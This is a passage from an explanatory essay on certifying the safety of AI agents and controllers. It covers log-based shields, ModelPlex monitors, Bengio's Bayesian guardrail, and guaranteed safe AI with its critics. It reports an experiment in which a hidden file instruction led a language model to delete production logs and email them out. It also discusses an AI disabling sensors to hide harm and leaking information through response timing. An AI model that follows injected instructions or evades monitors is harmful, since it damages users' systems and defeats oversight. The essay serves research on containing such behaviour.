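The agent's behaviour could bias these estimates. For example, if an agent stops using a call as soon as it fails, the last recorded attempt is always a failure. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n before they look at the logs and use only the first n observations. If the logs contain fewer than n, the confidence set includes every possible probability, so the calculation treats the action as if it always led to the worst state on the list.

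The risk calculation works backwards from the end of the task. With no steps left, the risk is 1 if harm has occurred and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step, the calculation considers every permitted action, moves as much probability towards the riskiest next state as the confidence set allows, and keeps the action with the highest risk. Suppose a call is equally likely to lead to a state with a 10 percent risk or to one with no risk. Its estimated risk is 5 percent. If the confidence set allows 3.2 percentage points of probability to move to the riskier state, the estimate rises to about 5.3 percent.

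The calculation assumes the worst permitted action at every step, so no controller can exceed the resulting ceiling, even if it remembers everything or tries to cause harm. The certificate therefore covers any language model behind the filter.

An algorithm also chooses the shield. It starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until the ceiling is low enough, giving priority to high-risk actions that the task rarely needs. It always finds a shield because it can forbid everything except halting, which does no harm. The same logs can serve both to choose the shield and to certify it, because the choice of shield doesn't affect whether the confidence sets contain the truth.

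### Seven controllers behind one shield

Baheri and Wei tested the method in a simulated file system, where the agent had to obtain confirmation and then change a production file. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never came near the dangerous sequences of calls. They built five shields from these logs and let an adversary choose the worst actions that each one permitted:

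| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with the adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids actions seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses a Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

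The shield in the first row is a certainty-equivalent design. It assigned disasters a probability of zero because the logs contained none. Baheri and Wei's method instead blocks unobserved actions that could lead to harm, so the logs only have to cover normal operation.

They then put seven controllers behind the shield: the scripted agent, and three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 at two randomness settings each. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7 percent of a controller's episodes ended in harm. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm.

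Without the shield, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacks. The shield blocked all the injected deletions, and the model still completed 55.3 percent of its tasks, the same as without it. One medium-sized model's completion rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent because, after the shield rejected its premature attempts to change permissions, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The certificate covers only harm, so a model can still fail at its tasks. The smallest model, with randomness off, began every episode with a forbidden call and never completed a task.

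### What the shield assumes and what it costs

The shield removes the need for a claim about the policy but makes the claim about the world more demanding. The confidence sets must be right for every permitted action in every state the agent can reach, including actions that a sensible agent would never take. If the engineers leave a possible next state off their list, the guarantee fails.

The yes-or-no facts must also capture everything in the agent's past that affects what happens next. If an omitted detail can change the probabilities by one percentage point, the ceiling for a ten-step task rises by up to ten points. Baheri and Wei look for such details with a statistical test on the logs. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven state-action pairs it could check. But passing the test doesn't prove that the list of facts is complete.

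Halting must always be possible and safe. That is reasonable for a file system but not for a car on a motorway.

The certificate carries over to a new language model only if the environment doesn't react to who is acting. A file system deletes a file the same way whichever model issues the command. A customer who scrutinizes one agent's requests more than another's would violate this assumption, as would the drivers who learned to cut in front of a cautious car.

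The shield limits what the agent can do, and the extent varies a great deal. In a second test, the agent had to cross a seven-by-seven grid around a dangerous block in the middle, and 16 percent of its moves slipped. With 12,000 logged episodes and a permitted risk of 10 percent, the shield forbade 50.5 percent of the state-action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5 percent if the method could have used the observations it discarded. The certified risk was 7.2 percent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 percent. Baheri and Wei repeated the procedure on 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified risk every time.

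### Testing the finished agent

A certifier can do without a world model by running the finished agent in its real surroundings and counting the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. So if one policy completes 1,050 comparable runs without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

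In the file-system experiment, seven controllers shared the 1,050 runs, so the upper limit of 0.3 percent applies only to their average failure rate. For each controller alone, 150 runs give an upper limit of 2 percent. Neither limit applies to an eighth controller, or to the same seven under more frequent attacks. The shield's certificate covers both cases if its assumptions hold.

The rule of three also requires runs that weren't used to design the policy. A developer with limited data has to decide how much to withhold from training, because withholding more improves the measurement but makes the policy worse. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use all the data for both training and measurement.

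Suppose a developer has recorded 1,050 gusts of wind and wants a controller that keeps a drone on course. Pick-to-Learn starts with any controller and tries it on every gust. If the controller fails on any, the procedure adds the gust with the worst failure to a training list and designs a new controller from that list. It then tries the new controller on the gusts outside the list, and repeats these steps until the controller succeeds on all of them.

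The length of the list determines the guarantee. If the controller learned from only a few gusts and can handle all the others, it has probably not just memorized the data. With N gusts, a list of length k and confidence 1 − δ, the bound on the failure rate is the value of ε, at or above k/N, that satisfies an equation equivalent to the one in the paper:

Nε × P(exactly k failures) = δ × P(more than k failures),

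where the probabilities are for N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. For 1,050 gusts and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.4 percent if the initial controller already handles every gust, and about 2.1 percent if the list has ten gusts. The first figure is higher than the 0.3 percent from the rule of three because the procedure was free to learn from any gust that caused a failure.

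The guarantee holds for any design algorithm, including neural network training, and the developer doesn't need to know how gusts are distributed. The developer can also compare several designs and avoid the optimizer's curse. If each of ten designs has a certificate at 99.9 percent confidence, the developer can pick any of them and still have 99 percent confidence in its certificate. At the stricter 99.9 percent level, the bound for a list of ten gusts is about 2.7 percent.

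But Pick-to-Learn requires knowing how each new controller would have handled a recorded gust. The recording can't show this, because a different controller was flying the drone. The developer must either reproduce the gust on a real drone or use a world model to calculate the drone's response, although neither option requires a model of the gusts' distribution.

The gusts must also be drawn independently from the conditions the drone will meet. A thousand gusts from one stormy afternoon don't satisfy this. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use sampled runs to identify regions of states where a learned policy is probably safe. They describe the assumption that these runs resemble those in deployment as trivial, but it is the assumption most likely to fail when a policy is used outside the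 laboratory. Their method also generates new training scenarios from the states whose safety is in doubt. Each round of training changes the policy, which then needs a new certificate.

### Checking the model during operation

A monitor can check a world model during each run. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) start from a computer-checked proof that every behaviour a model allows is safe. From the same model they derive a monitor that checks whether the model allows the change from one measurement to the next. If the system started in a state the proof covers, and every pair of successive measurements has passed the check, the current state is safe.

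Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, and at least once a second a controller sets the flow anywhere from 1 litre per second out to 1 litre per second in. In the model, the controller may choose any inflow that can't make the tank overflow before it next sets the flow. With 9.5 litres in the tank, the limit is 0.5 litres per second.

The obvious thing to monitor is whether the tank has overflowed, but by then it is too late. The monitor instead checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. That is hard to calculate on the spot, because the model contains loops and differential equations. A theorem prover therefore reduces the question to arithmetic in advance. If the tank held x litres, the controller chose a flow f, and t seconds have passed, the conditions are:

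- f is between −1 and 10 − x.
- The tank now holds x + ft litres.
- t is between 0 and 1, and neither measured volume is negative.

ModelPlex produces three monitors from this material. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. If an untested controller requests 0.8 litres per second when the limit is 0.5, the monitor rejects the request. The model monitor compares the result with the prediction. If the controller set the inflow to 0.3 litres per second and the tank holds 9.9 litres a second later instead of the predicted 9.8, the real tank no longer fits the model. The prediction monitor allows for such deviations in advance. If an unexplained flow of up to 0.1 litres per second is possible, this monitor lowers the inflow limit from 0.5 to 0.4.

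In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a simple controller with its own safety proof takes over from a complicated one when a monitor detects a problem. This lets engineers use a high-performance controller that nobody can verify. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitors are correct and a check on the physics as well as the commands. According to *Slow Down, Move Over*, the safety proof also applies to a real state that passes the check.

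### When the warning comes too late

The fallback controller works well against bad commands because it can replace them before they take effect. Errors in the model are harder to handle. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that the fallback can recover from such an error if it steps in at the moment the deviation begins. But a monitor can detect the deviation only from its physical effects, at the next measurement.

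The system may still be safe at that moment but have no safe action left. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The braking car introduced at the beginning can get into this position on a wet road, where its brakes slow it at 4 m/s² instead of 5. In the worst case, it starts to brake from 10 m/s just over 10 m from the obstacle. After 0.1 s, its speed is 9.6 m/s instead of 9.5, so the model monitor raises an alarm. The car now has about 9 m left and needs 11.5 m to stop. The fallback can only keep braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

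The designer can prevent this by deciding in advance how wrong the model might be. If the designer allows for brakes as weak as 4 m/s², the threshold for braking rises from 12 m to 14.5 m, and the car stops in time on the wet road. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee recovery only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known bound. Without one, the monitors still trigger the fallback as soon as the measurements reveal a problem, but recovery is not guaranteed.

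Part of the model claim therefore has to hold before the system runs, although it can be much looser than usual. The bound also has to be large enough to cover ordinary noise. A monitor based on an exact model of the tank would trigger the fallback at almost every measurement, because no real sensor or valve is exact. But if the bound is too large, the controller has to keep the tank emptier than necessary.

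### Preparing for the most pessimistic plausible theory

Engineers can list the ways a tank or a car might differ from its model. But for a general AI system, there may be many competing theories of how the world works, and no one knows which is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts too high a risk of harm.

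They compare it to a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is true. Averaging their predictions might hide the danger if the member with the true theory is in the minority. If the committee always adopts the highest predicted risk, it can't underestimate the true risk. But then one eccentric member could veto everything, so the committee should ignore theories that the evidence has made very unlikely.

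Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it after every observation. The proof uses the fact that if a theory is true, the inverse of its probability doesn't grow on average. The evidence can be misleading for a while, but the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the prior was 1 percent and δ is 5 percent, then with probability at least 95 percent, the true theory's probability never falls below 0.05 percent.

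The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by their current probability. It treats a theory as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts.

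The data don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result that uses only the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. This result holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

The main bound can be very cautious. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 9.9 and 0.1 percent, and predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 60 percent. Their weighted average prediction is about 0.25 percent. If α is 0.0004, all three theories count as plausible and the bound is 60 percent. If α is 0.01, the third theory no longer counts as plausible and the bound is 1 percent, but the theorem then requires a much higher prior for the true theory.

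### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simple game. In each round, an agent pulls one of ten levers on a machine and receives a reward. A hidden rule determines each lever's average reward, and the agent initially considers 1,024 possible rules equally likely. The game lasts at most 25 rounds, but ends early if a reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the machine explode. The levers with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous.

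Over 10,000 games, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The theorem gives a 95 percent guarantee only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the very cautious range.

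At large values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. A high overall rate of cautious estimates can therefore hide errors about the most dangerous actions.

Even a guardrail with access to the hidden rule didn't prevent explosions when it allowed a 10 percent risk per action. Twenty-five actions at that risk would cause an explosion in about 93 percent of games. Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk unless the designer also limits the number of actions or counts later consequences as part of the harm.

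### When every theory is wrong

The game satisfies the theorem's most important condition by design, because the true rule is one of the 1,024. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the proof, argues that an open-ended system can't meet this condition independently. To confirm that the set includes a theory that is right about harm, someone would have to check whether the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve.

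This objection is strong, but the condition is still weaker than an ordinary model claim, since nobody has to know which theory is true. A developer can make the condition more plausible by including more theories, but this requires more caution. With a million equally likely theories and δ at 5 percent, α has to be below 5 in 100 million, so a theory with almost no support can block an action. If the true theory is not included and the data are independent, the probabilities still concentrate on the theories that fit the data best, but a theory can fit ordinary data well and be wrong about a rare disaster.

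The bound can partly protect against tampering with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, so the guardrail keeps both with high probability when α is small enough. If disabling the sensors counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable them.

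Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles. Nobody can calculate exact probabilities for theories of the whole world, so a neural network would have to approximate them. An agent that proposes actions might then learn to find the network's mistakes, just as a policy trained in a learned simulator exploits the simulator's mistakes. The definition of harm is also unsettled if it comes from instructions in ordinary language.

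*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper from Bengio's group, includes the guardrail in a broader proposal. It describes a "Scientist AI", a predictor that learns without feedback from its own actions in the world and is meant to have no goals of its own. As the critique points out, this addresses a different question, whether the predictor itself would pursue goals. The proposal still requires one of the theories to be true.

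### What has to be redone after a change

The four designs differ most in how they cope with change:

| Design | If the policy changes | If the world changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shield built from logs | Nothing, if the new policy uses the same tools and shield | Collect new logs, then recalculate the ceiling and perhaps the shield |
| Tests of the whole loop | Test the new policy, or repeat Pick-to-Learn | Collect new runs or scenarios |
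| ModelPlex | Nothing, since the monitor checks every command | Nothing within the allowed deviation; beyond it, a new model and proof |
| Bayesian guardrail | Nothing, if the theories allow for the new agent's behaviour | Nothing, if one of the theories already includes the change; otherwise new theories |

Tests of the whole loop are the most expensive option for a company that updates its language model every few months, because each update needs a new certificate. They may be the cheapest option for a company that keeps one policy and moves it to a new site, since they don't require a new proof or list of facts.

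The designs also differ in whether they detect changes in the world. ModelPlex compares each measurement with the model, and the Bayesian guardrail updates its theories after every observation. A shield built from old logs keeps permitting the same calls after a software update has changed their effects, and a failure rate from last year's tests isn't updated until someone repeats them. Delgrange proposes that learning agents recalculate their models' reliability as they collect data and treat poorly tested routes as uncertified. However, current estimates of a model's error often assume that the data distribution stays the same or that the agent has already explored every state.

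## Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that keep both claims, about the model and about the policy, and try to extend them to any AI system, including those more capable than people. Dalrymple and colleagues, who defined it, want developers to meet the standard that regulators set for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they think tests alone are too weak for that. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

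### Three components

By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that three components produce together:

- The world model must cover every future effect of the AI that matters for safety and, where feasible, err towards including too much.
- The safety specification sets the acceptable effects and risks, ideally through public deliberation.
- The verifier takes the policy and the world model and computes or bounds how well the policy meets the specification. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

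In guaranteed safe AI, the claim about the world model is that it covers reality. The verifier establishes the claim about the policy, which is that it meets the safety specification within that model. The specification itself makes neither claim, because it records a judgement about acceptable risk.

The world model here belongs to the verifier, not the agent. The AI itself can be an opaque network in which nobody can find any beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider proving properties of a readable policy directly, without a separate world model, but they suspect this is often harder. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

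*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes an arrangement called a gatekeeper. AI systems help experts write a world model and a specification, and other AI systems search for a proof that a controller meets the specification in that world model. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the controller runs only if the proof is correct.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples here are illustrations.

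| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data | A chatbot released after a round of testing |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | A video model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people can test against known science | A predictor that weighs many theories of a disease, including the published ones |
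| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | An epidemic model in which epidemiologists have checked every equation |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound abstractions of physical laws | A description of a chip in ones and zeros, with a proof that the physics of its transistors produces them |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A speed limiter that never passes on a command above 10 m/s, whatever its sensors report |

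The scale has no world model at either end. Level 5 gives the strongest assurance, but only about the relation between a system's inputs and its outputs. The speed limiter's proof can't cover pedestrians, and a car that stays within the limit can still hit one at 9 m/s. A specification that forbids harm needs a model of how the system's outputs affect people.

Even a perfect Level 4 model of physics would not be enough to determine, for example, whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with strong models of the machinery and weaker models of its interactions with people.

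### Sound without being exact

The proposal depends on models that are loose enough to include everything the real system can do. Suppose a model divides the real states into cells. Write f(x) for the set of real states that can follow state x, a(x) for the cell that contains x, and g(c) for the set of cells that the model allows after cell c. The model is a sound overapproximation if, for every real state x,

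a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x)).

For every real step, the model must allow the cell where that step ends. When the agent can choose between actions, this must hold for each action. The paper's more general definition also covers probabilities and lets several abstract states stand for one real state.

By induction, every real run then has a matching run in the model. If no run of the model enters a cell that contains an unsafe state, no real run reaches an unsafe state.

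For example, suppose a cart rolls forward between 0.5 and 1.2 m every second, and the model uses cells 1 m long. Depending on where it is in a cell, the cart can stay in that cell, reach the next, or reach the one after that, so the model has to allow all three. The model therefore allows the cart to advance two cells every second, which the real cart can't do. If the cart starts in the first metre of the track, it stays short of 13 m for ten seconds, but the model allows it to reach 20 m. If there is a wall at 15 m, the cart won't hit it in those ten seconds, but the model can't be used to prove this.

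Cells 10 cm long solve this. The model then allows movement of at most 12 cells per second, and its limit after ten seconds is also 13 m. This takes ten times as many cells, and the number grows much faster for a system with many variables. At the other extreme, a model that allows any state to follow any other is always sound, but it can't be used to prove anything about the system.

### Why the specification needs the model

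An example specification in Dalrymple's thesis requires the AI to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The verifier evaluates this by running the world model twice on the same unknown circumstances, once with the AI acting and once with it doing nothing.

Suppose a model of an electricity grid has a million equally likely scenarios. With the AI in control, blackouts injure people in 300 of them. In 250 of those, the same people would have been injured even if the AI had done nothing, so only 50 count against the AI. That is half the limit of one in 10,000, so the AI passes. A second model has the same outcomes when the AI is in control, but predicts that if the AI did nothing, human operators would prevent the injuries in 100 of those 250 scenarios. Under this model, 150 scenarios count against the AI, so it fails.

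Records of the AI running the grid could not show which model is right, because the two models differ only in what they predict would have happened otherwise. A reviewer can judge from the specification alone that a risk of one in 10,000 is acceptable, but needs the model to determine which policies the specification permits. In this case, the answer depends on a part of the model that the AI's operation never tests.

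### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have made the most detailed criticisms of these proposals. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson argues that proofs concern systems of symbols, not the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, its engineers had a guarantee that certain internal bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof about the landing itself or about whether a transistor would short-circuit.

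Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model but replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 31 or 48. This answers the general objection. The braking car's certificate was also arithmetic about symbols, and a tape measure was enough to relate it to the actual road.

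It is still an open question whether anyone can establish such a connection where the stakes are highest. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, but representing it as three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann points out that this model has no certified error bound. It is evidence that simple models can be useful, which is easier to achieve than soundness.

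### Viruses and initial conditions

Biology is a harder case. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Ammann replies that guaranteeing safety requires far less. One could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too.

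This replaces an infeasible calculation with a very difficult one, but it also narrows the specification, which would no longer rule out a virus that can't enter human cells but could destroy a wheat crop. The test is sound only if its model of protein binding never misses a match. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that an earlier proposal, for machines that would prove each DNA sequence safe, would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

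Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote that earlier proposal, describes a more modest version in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proofs would show only that the synthesis machine keeps to the list. This needs no model of the human body, because the board's judgement takes its place. But the machine can't make anything new until the board approves it.

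Dickson's third objection is that a proof about the world needs detailed data about its starting state, and nobody can collect that for a human body or brain. The reply is stronger here, because Dalrymple asks for a guarantee that holds for every starting state in a family of plausible ones, so nobody has to know the actual one.

How much that helps depends on the dynamics. For the unsteered cart whose deviations grew by 10 percent per step, a 1 mm uncertainty in the starting position grows to almost 14 m after 100 steps. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for fields where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

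### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, points out that a developer with a world model, a specification and a verifier still has to convince people that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this moves the problem without solving it, and that it would be better to ask directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

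That description is accurate, and it applies to every split certificate. Moving a problem is still progress if the problem becomes easier to solve or if one solution can be used many times. Measuring a sensor's error takes less work than a billion hours of road tests, and the measurement stays useful when the planning code changes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar reuse, since developers could check many AI systems against the same model and specification. A model of human biology may well fail the first condition, though, because checking it could be harder than running trials of the particular drug.

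Hatfield-Dodds also thinks the weights of large AI models are intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees but doesn't think this affects the proposal, which doesn't require proving anything about a large model's weights. As Omohundro explains, the AI can compute in any way, as long as it delivers each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification.

Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best, and Ammann regards short periods as enough. In a variant of the Simplex design, an untrusted controller runs for as long as a backup controller could still bring the system to safety, so the verifier has to check only a couple of steps ahead. But somebody still has to prove that the backup can keep the system safe from every state where it might take over, possibly for a long time. The design also requires that the system can return to safety, as a drone can by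 landing. Nobody can recall a virus after its release or instructions after their publication.

Ammann also relies on runtime monitors to catch errors in the model. A commenter under the reply, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, objects that monitors would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This is unfair, because the guarantee is conditional on the model being accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. The commenter's better objection is that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that it is needed.

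Ammann's final defence is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage when somebody can test them. But a list of 10,000 explicit assumptions about cell biology, most of them untested, may deserve less trust than a single clinical trial.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI only has to predict well along the plan it has chosen and can correct its course as it goes, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen.

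### How loose can a model of people be?

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check every one. Such a model is sound if the set is large enough, but the AI is allowed to do less as the set grows.

Suppose a car passes somebody standing 1 m from its path, who may step out at any moment. The car reacts instantly and brakes at 5 m/s². It drives on if its front will get past before the person reaches the path, and otherwise it has to stop short. At a speed of v m/s, the car covers vt metres in the t seconds the person needs to reach the path, and it needs v²/10 metres to stop. In the worst case, the car is just over vt metres away when the person steps out, too far to get past in time. Its stopping distance must therefore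 be at most vt, so v can be at most 10t.

| Highest speed the model allows the person | Time to reach the path | Highest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 s | 10 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s |
| 8 m/s | 0.125 s | 1.25 m/s |

Some people can sprint at 8 m/s. A model that allows for them restricts the car to less than walking pace on any street with a narrow pavement. A model that assumes pedestrians never exceed 1 m/s lets the car drive normally, but is false because people sometimes run into the road. A usable certificate would have to include the probability that someone runs, a statistic that somebody has to measure and keep up to date.

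Large groups are easier to model. If a million households can each draw up to 10 kW, a model without further assumptions has to allow for a total demand of 10 GW. If each household draws 1 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kW, and they act independently, the total will almost never exceed 1.005 GW. The second model is far more useful to a grid controller, but it requires households to act independently, and a heatwave or a popular football match makes them act alike. A controller can have the same effect by changing electricity prices. The useful models lie between these two, and each depends on some assumption about how people behave.

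For free conversation, this approach may not be able to give a useful guarantee. If a model allows a reader to respond to any text in any way, then for every message there is a possible reader who does harm after reading it and wouldn't have done so otherwise. Under a specification like Dalrymple's, checked against every possible reader, only silence passes. To permit even the word "yes", the model has to rule out some responses, and the grounds for that must come from psychology. Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots.

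One proposal is to limit how much the AI can communicate. If a verifier proves that a solution is both correct and the only correct one, the AI's sole choice is whether to provide it, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter on Ammann's reply suggests combining this limit with a model of people in which nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits. The commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for N, and that an AI might leak extra bits through how long it takes to answer. An ordinary paragraph of English contains hundreds of bits. Another critic asks what fraction of economically valuable work could still be done under such a restriction.

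### Proofs are getting cheaper

Dickson predicted that AI would help too late, because any AI able to remove the obstacles would be so advanced that the danger would already have arrived. Ammann expected help sooner and pointed out that AI success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent within a year.

AI has since gone well beyond that in finding proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture had been a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard optimization problems. OpenAI also released a formal version of the proof for Lean. Few safety arguments for engineered systems need mathematics as deep as this proof's.

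Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but argued that the hardest work comes earlier, in writing the model and the specification, and that a better prover does not make either of them correct. A better prover can also make mistakes in them more dangerous, since a stronger search is more likely to find a plan that can be proved safe only because the model is wrong.

AI can speed up the writing of models too. Ammann suggests using it to draft parts of a model, find contradictions and generate surprising consequences for experts to examine. Ammann doesn't want to automate the work completely, because an AI's errors or deliberate sabotage could then end up in the model. Comparing a model with reality also takes experiments. Lean can reject a faulty proof within seconds, but no program can determine from a model's text whether two proteins bind.

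So Dickson's prediction already looks wrong for software, where the world model consists mostly of the rules of a programming language and a computer. It is still unresolved for biology and society.

### An impossibility argument

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the obstacle is mathematical and that no engineering progress can remove it. The first part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Considering only finite computers doesn't help if a single verifier has to cover all of them.

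These theorems rule out a verifier that gives the right answer about every program. A gatekeeper has an easier task, because it can reject a safe program that it fails to prove safe. The certification methods in *Pandora's Toolbox* also miss some safe agents. A gatekeeper also checks only one system in one model at a time. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can decide safety for any single finite structure, although the search may take too long to be practical, as it does for chess. Developers can respond by choosing systems that are easy to verify.

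The second part concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. Some self-modification rules make at least one safe program unsafe and do not turn a program that never answers into a safe one. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for any such rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule changes that program's safety status. The paper concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe now will be safe after its next change, and that lasting certificates are possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

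A small example shows that neither conclusion follows. A heating controller contains a program that is supposed to give a temperature for every future day, and each night the controller rewrites itself by dropping the first day. It counts as safe if the program gives a temperature for every day and today's is at most 25 degrees. A controller with 20 degrees today and 30 tomorrow is safe now and unsafe after the change, so the theorem applies. But if a controller is safe today, its program will certainly give a temperature for tomorrow, so an algorithm can run the program and check whether that temperature is at most 25 degrees.

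A lasting certificate is possible too. Suppose the controller sets each day's temperature to 15 degrees plus the next decimal digit of π. The function it computes keeps changing, but the temperature never exceeds 24 degrees, so anyone can certify that limit permanently.

The theorem rules out a universal checker for arbitrary self-modifications, so a developer who wants a lasting guarantee has to restrict how the agent can modify itself, for instance by requiring a new proof with each change.

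Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor that can audit a general AI must be a general AI too, and so needs its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

### ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to build such a system. In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple set out to show that the gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI. One group of projects would build the modelling language and proof checker, a second would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to systems such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Dalrymple argued that the world's competing developers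 would have reason to agree to the approach if it could end the danger within 15 years and deliver more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

ARIA dropped the second part first, cancelling the £18 million award for machine learning and moving the money into tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills.

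Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that the original plan assumed dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption has proved false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally powerful AI without one.

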